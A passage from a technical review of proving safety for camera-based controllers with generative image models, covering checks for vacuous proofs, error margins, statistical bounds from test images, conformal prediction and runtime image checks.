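Even a box that contains 99.5% of the prior can give a doubtful guarantee, as the clothing decoder of Toledo and colleagues shows. With the decoder in place, the verifier nnenum proved 25 problems (there were only 20 properties, so the 25 must include repeated runs). On the classifier alone, verifiers proved few or none of the properties, as Toledo and colleagues had expected. They see this as an opportunity to prove properties that hold only for relevant inputs, but they say that it requires a faithful generator. Their generator had 24 hidden neurons to produce every kind of clothing in the dataset. The properties may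 hold for real clothes, or the decoder may have been unable to generate the exceptions.

Mode collapse, like blur, makes proofs easier by reducing the range of images. Katz and colleagues rejected a collapsed generator, and a proof that used it would not have covered the controller's response to a centreline dash. An engineer who chose the generator with the most cells proved safe would tend to pick the one with the least variety.

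The survey *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that testing guided by a model of the data finds more meaningful faults but gives no deterministic guarantee. A proof does give one, so it needs its own checks that the guarantee isn't vacuous. Existing tools allow several such checks.

One test for a vacuous guarantee is to replace the controller with one that ignores its images. If the proof still succeeds, it provides no evidence about perception. The guarantees for the roughly 3,775 braking cells that are safe with any controller fail this test. The proof that the taxiing aircraft converges to the centre passes, because an aircraft with a fixed steering angle would not return to the centre from everywhere in the starting region.

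Another check is to run the proof with all latent variables fixed at zero and compare the results. If the same cells are safe with and without the latent box, the box may be too small to matter, or the controller may be robust to everything in it. Measuring how much the images and the controller's actions vary over the box would help distinguish the two cases.

The result depends heavily on the size of the box. In the clothing experiment with eight latent variables, the search found counterexamples in 25 of 100 runs at c = 0.25, where the box holds about two millionths of the prior probability, and in 95 at c = 1.25, where it holds 15%. The classifier and decoder were the same in both cases, so searching only the smaller box would have missed most of the failures.

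Reporting these results also guards against narrowing the box until the failures disappear. Katz and colleagues narrowed their latent range after analysing their first verification results, but they say so and checked the effect on recall.

The most demanding test is to plant a fault in the controller and repeat the proof. An engineer could, for example, make the taxiing controller steer the wrong way whenever a dash appears in the image. The proof should then fail if the generator is adequate, but it might still succeed with the collapsed generator, which never draws a dash. The test can detect only gaps that someone thinks of in advance, but these include missing conditions that an engineer already expects to matter, such as shadows, worn paint and low sun.

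## Carrying a proof from generated images to a real camera

A proof over generated images may not carry over to a real vehicle, because the generator's images differ from the simulator's, and the simulator's differ from a real camera's. The taxiing and braking studies used simulated frames throughout, so their measurements of image error cover only the difference between generator and simulator. The work on faces and lighting changes includes real photographs, but its proofs cover single images, not a moving vehicle.

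If every simulated image lies within a distance r₁ of some generated image, and every photograph lies within r₂ of the simulated image for the same state, then every photograph lies within r₁ + r₂ of a generated image. Training the generator on photographs, as Akinwande and colleagues propose, would remove the simulator from this argument, but it would require measuring the vehicle's state each time the camera takes a picture. For the taxiing aircraft, a 10 cm error in that measurement is more than half the width of a grid cell.

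### Widening the range of actions

Suppose that for every real image I taken in state s, some z in the latent box gives an image G(s, z) within a distance r of I. Suppose also that the controller's action changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two images. Then

|C(I) − C(G(s, z))| ≤ L · r.

If the verifier has shown that the action lies between a and b for all generated images in a cell, the action on the real image lies between a − Lr and b + Lr. An engineer can widen every cell's interval this way, recompute where each cell leads, and repeat the proof. If the proof still succeeds, it covers the real camera, provided both assumptions hold and the equations of motion are right.

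For the taxiing cell about 5 m from the centreline, the assumed steering range of −4.5° to −3.2° led to 15 successor cells. If r is 0.5 and L is 2° per unit of distance, which are also made-up values, the range grows by 1° on each side, to between −5.5° and −2.2°. After one second, the heading lies between −5.52° and −1.73° and the position between 4.76 m and 5.11 m. These two ranges form a rectangle that touches 27 cells, and the starting cell would be inconclusive if any of them were unsafe.

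A guaranteed L is usually much larger than 2°. The invented controller that finds its position from one bright dash is linear, so its L is easy to calculate exactly, and it comes to 96.5° of steering per unit. With r = 0.5, every range would grow by 48° on each side, and no proof would survive that. Yet only one pattern of error changes the steering by so much, a faint ramp of brightness that runs from 0.07 too dark at one side of the picture to 0.07 too bright at the other. A random pattern of the same size would typically change the steering by about 4°, and deleting the dash, an error of size 0.4, changes it by 1.1°. L allows for the worst pattern in every image, whether or not the generator ever makes that mistake. (Low sun might produce such a ramp, so in this case the large L also reveals a real weakness.)

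The exact L is hard to compute for a deep network. Multiplying upper bounds for the separate layers gives a simple upper bound on L, but if the bound for each of eight layers is twice too large, the product is 256 times too large. L also has to hold at the steepest point anywhere in pixel space, unless it is computed separately for the neighbourhood of the generated images.

### A noise ball around each generated image

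A verifier can do without L by bounding

C(G(s, z) + e)

for every pattern e that changes each pixel by at most ε. This places a noise ball around every generated image, where the older robustness proofs placed one around a single photograph. The latent variables still account for large changes such as a moving dash, and the ball only has to cover what the generator gets wrong. The bounds can be much tighter than Lr because they depend on how the controller behaves near these images. For the taxiing chain, the drawback is 128 more inputs, most of which the verifier will have to bound without splitting.

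The ball must also be large enough to contain the real images, which looks difficult for the taxiing controller. The distilled generator has a root-mean-square error of 0.0407 per pixel at the centre of its latent box. An image's largest pixel error is never smaller than its root-mean-square error, so covering all the test images from that latent value requires an ε of at least 0.0407. The best of the newer world models would still need 0.032. But in the stress tests of Julian and colleagues, disturbances of only 0.028 per pixel drove the aircraft off the taxiway. The comparison is rough, because other latent values may fit better and the steering rule in those tests had slightly different constants. Still, it suggests that a ball large enough to cover even the simulator's images, let alone a real camera's, would include images that make the controller fail.

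A noise ball is also an inefficient way to describe errors that follow a pattern, such as a real image that is uniformly brighter than the generated one. One extra latent variable for overall brightness covers that error without a ball. An engineer could add such variables for the most common errors and keep a small ball for the rest.

### What 10,000 test images can show

Both methods assume that every real image lies close to a generated one. Nobody can check every real image, but testing a sample can give an upper bound on how often the assumption fails.

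Let p be the miss rate per frame, the share of real images that lie farther than r from every generated image for their state. The chance that n independent test images all fall within r is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this chance is below 5% if p is larger than 0.03%, so if all 10,000 images pass, p is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The test images must not have been used to train or select the generator. Setting r to the largest distance found among them gives the same limit. The test needs no verifier, because an image passes if any latent value generates an image close enough to it.

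A vehicle makes many decisions in a row, and a single miss may be enough to take it outside the proven set. The union bound limits the chance of at least one miss to the sum of the chances for each decision. This gives 0.48% over the 16 decisions in which the taxiing aircraft converged to the centre. The braking car slows by at least 2.53 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s, so it makes up to 238 decisions before it stops from 30 m/s, and its limit is 7.1%. At 20 frames a second, the limit reaches 100% in less than three minutes, so the test gives no information about an hour of driving, which has 72,000 frames. Bringing the limit for an hour down to 1% would take about 21.6 million independent images without a miss.

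These results would still be weak without the union bound. If misses occurred independently, the chance of at least one miss in 238 decisions would be up to 6.9%. Real misses probably come in clusters, for instance on one evening with low sun, so the same miss rate per frame affects fewer drives. An engineer can use this by testing whole drives. If 300 independent drives contain no miss, the chance of a miss in the next drive is below 1%, however many frames it has.

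Counting clustered images as independent also overstates the evidence. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 braking images, but in only 240 drives, each with the sun at one altitude. If every image had passed such a test, the limit calculated from the number of images would be 0.02%. But the data contain only 240 independent samples of lighting conditions, which give a limit of 1.2%.

The most important assumption is that the test images come from the states and conditions the vehicle meets in use. If all 10,000 were taken on dry days and it rains 5% of the time, the miss rate could be as high as 5%, because the test doesn't check behaviour in the rain. The union bound is valid if the engineer draws the test frames evenly from all the time steps of representative runs, with the controller steering from the real camera. Images taken at evenly spread positions, like those commonly used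 for training, may include very few from the places where the vehicle spends most of its time.

A test can avoid both r and L by running the controller on each real image and checking whether its action lies within the range that the proof used for that cell. If 10,000 actions pass, the same arithmetic limits the chance that a run leaves the proven set. An image can pass even if it is far from everything the generator can draw, which is fine for this purpose. The disadvantage is that the test must be rerun after every change to the controller, though it can reuse the same photographs.

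### Margins for whole runs

If some actions fall slightly outside their ranges, the engineer needs a margin, which conformal prediction can set from data. The engineer records the largest error at any time in each of 99 runs. With probability at least 95%, the largest error in a new run from the same source will be no greater than the 95th smallest recorded error. The errors can follow any distribution, but the new run has to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the data which run was new.

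The first version of the deterministic world-model study, by Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, applies this to the distance between two trajectories. Both start in the same state, but one uses the camera's images and the other the world model's. The "camera" is again the program that draws the Gym tasks. For each pair, the study adds up the deviations of all the state's components, takes the largest total over 20 steps, and uses the 95% value as a margin. The margins were 0.093 for CartPole, 0.022 for MountainCar and 0.049 for Pendulum. (Another version gives 0.0047 for CartPole.)

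These margins explain much of the drop in certified cells reported earlier. The CartPole goal requires the pole to be within 12° of vertical at the end. The margin of 0.093 radians is 5.3°, so the proof has to keep the pole within 6.7° in the world model. The share of safe cells with a proof fell from 85% to 13%. For MountainCar, the car only has to reach 0.522 instead of 0.5, and the share hardly changed. Part of the loss is avoidable, because the sum mixes metres, radians and speeds, and the analysis widens every component by the whole sum. A separate margin for the angle would be no larger at the same coverage.

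In that version's theorem, the real run stays inside the widened sets at every step, but the program widens only the last set. This is enough to verify that the system reaches a goal at the final step, but not that it avoids danger on the way. The 95% is also an average over starting states. CartPole has 3,600 starting cells, and if the starting states are spread evenly across them, the guarantee could hold even if runs from 180 of those cells always left the widened sets.

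### Different error bounds for different places

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses no generator. Its proof gives the controller the true value of the quantity that the perception network estimates, plus an unknown error within some bound. The bound comes from recorded runs and varies by region of the state space, because perception is harder in some regions than in others.

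For each region and each run, the method records the largest error while the vehicle is in that region. A union bound divides the 5% chance of failure among the regions. With seven equal shares and 1,500 runs that all visit a region, the error bound for that region is the tenth-largest recorded error. The method doesn't need another union bound over time steps, because each recorded error is the largest over all the steps a run spends in the region. If the 5% were divided among 90 time steps instead, each step would get 0.056%, and conformal prediction would need at least 1,799 runs to give a finite bound.

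They tested this on Mountain Car with a perception network that estimates the car's position from 400 × 600 pixel images. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blurred images, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. A search program chose the regions so that the bounds would be tightest early in the run and where the car spends most of its time. They compared this with an earlier method by Cleaveland and colleagues, which sets a bound for each time step but weights the steps to cover whole runs.

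| Error bounds | Sum of the reachable sets' widths | Largest width | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Four regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| By time step (best of four runs) | 5.508 | 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Using seven regions gave reachable sets about a fifth smaller than the best bounds by time step did. These sets took five times as long to compute because a reachable set that overlaps several regions splits into branches, each with its own error bound.

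The other test was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser scans. The largest errors occurred near the corner. In this test, bounds by region were only slightly better than bounds by time step. The best reachable set with regions covered 2.456 m² instead of 2.469 m² and kept the car 20.95 cm from the walls instead of 19.82 cm. The paper's claim of significantly smaller reachable sets in both cases holds only for Mountain Car.

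Geng, Waite and colleagues describe the blur as a test of the guarantee under a shift in the images. The perception network was trained without blur, but the runs that set the bounds had the same blur as the runs that tested them. The test therefore shows that calibration can make up for a network that performs badly in known conditions. It does not show whether the guarantee holds when conditions change after calibration, as they would if someone calibrated in a simulator and then drove outdoors.

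Similar methods can cover errors in the equations of motion. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the next state and use conformal prediction to bound how far the real trajectory strays from the predicted one (*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*). They calibrated with 1,000 runs, allowed a 10% chance of error, and then tried to prove safety from 2,000 new starting states. In most of their environments, the union bound over time steps and the weighted method of Cleaveland and colleagues gave almost the same result, because the errors were about equally large at every step. But on Mountain Car, the errors varied widely across the state space. Dividing up the state space is therefore worthwhile only if the errors are uneven.

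Their guarantee is a product. If V is the number of starting states with a proof, N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the probability of a safe run is at least

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

Even if every starting state gets a proof, the guarantee is only 83%. The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds for each starting state, whereas standard conformal prediction provides it only on average. A smaller α and more runs could strengthen the guarantee, but making it suitable for a road vehicle would take far more data than any of these experiments used.

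### One network on two sets of images

The simplest check of whether a proof might carry over is to run the same perception network on real and generated images. Katz and colleagues compared the distributions of the network's errors on simulator images and on generated ones, and found them similar. But two distributions can agree even though the controller behaves differently. Suppose the network places the aircraft 1 m too far from the centreline on the simulator images and 1 m too close to it on the generated ones. If the aircraft is equally often on either side, half the errors are +1 m and half are −1 m in both sets, yet the controller steers too strongly on the simulator images and too weakly on the generated ones. The comparison therefore needs to match the images by state, which would reveal the difference.

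The trajectory comparison by Geng, Zhou and colleagues matches the starting states and includes how errors build up over time. But errors can cancel out along a trajectory, so it is most useful alongside a comparison of single images. Both comparisons would be more informative with photographs instead of the simulator's images, and neither requires a new verification method.

Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ward and colleagues for the claim that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems. This supports using world models to look for faults, but it is much weaker evidence for proofs, because a proof over a model doesn't cover failures that the model leaves out. Suppose a robot fails in 20 kinds of situation. Ten failures appear in the world model, and nine of them also occur on the robot. The transfer rate is 90%, but the model misses 11 of the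 robot's 20 failures. A proof over a model that contains none of those 11 situations could succeed while the robot still fails in them. To find such gaps, one would have to start from the robot's failures and check whether the world model reproduces them.

### Checking each image during operation

A vehicle can also check the central assumption while moving. For each new image, a program searches for a latent value z that brings G(s, z) within r of the image. If it finds one, the widened proof covers the controller's next action; otherwise, the vehicle switches to a fallback such as braking. With this check, the proof no longer depends on every real image being close to a generated one, because the controller acts only on images that pass.

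An imperfect search is safe here, because overlooking a good match only causes a false alarm. An encoder could speed up the search by suggesting a starting point for z. Distance to the generator's images is also a better criterion than a general realism score. Riccio and Tonella's automatic validators missed faults that people saw, and even a perfectly realistic photograph may lie outside the set that the proof covers.

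The check requires at least a rough estimate of the state. If the program searched over all distances, a picture of a car 30 m ahead would pass even when the car was only 20 m away. The vehicle therefore needs a second source of information, such as radar, and the program should search only the states consistent with it. The widened intervals for all those states then apply. The second sensor may be too coarse for the controller to steer by but still good enough to rule out a gross error.

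The fallback needs a proof as well. This is easy for the braking car, since full braking never brings it closer to the obstacle than the controller would have. It is harder for an aircraft, which may be in another aircraft's way if it stops on a runway and can't stop at all if it is about to land.

False alarms limit how strict the check can be. If 0.03% of ordinary frames fail it, a car that processes 20 frames a second brakes unnecessarily about 22 times an hour. Waiting for three failures in a row before braking would prevent most of these alarms if they were isolated, but the proof would then have to allow any action during those three frames. In the braking system, 0.15 s without braking at 30 m/s adds about 3 m to the shortest stopping distance.
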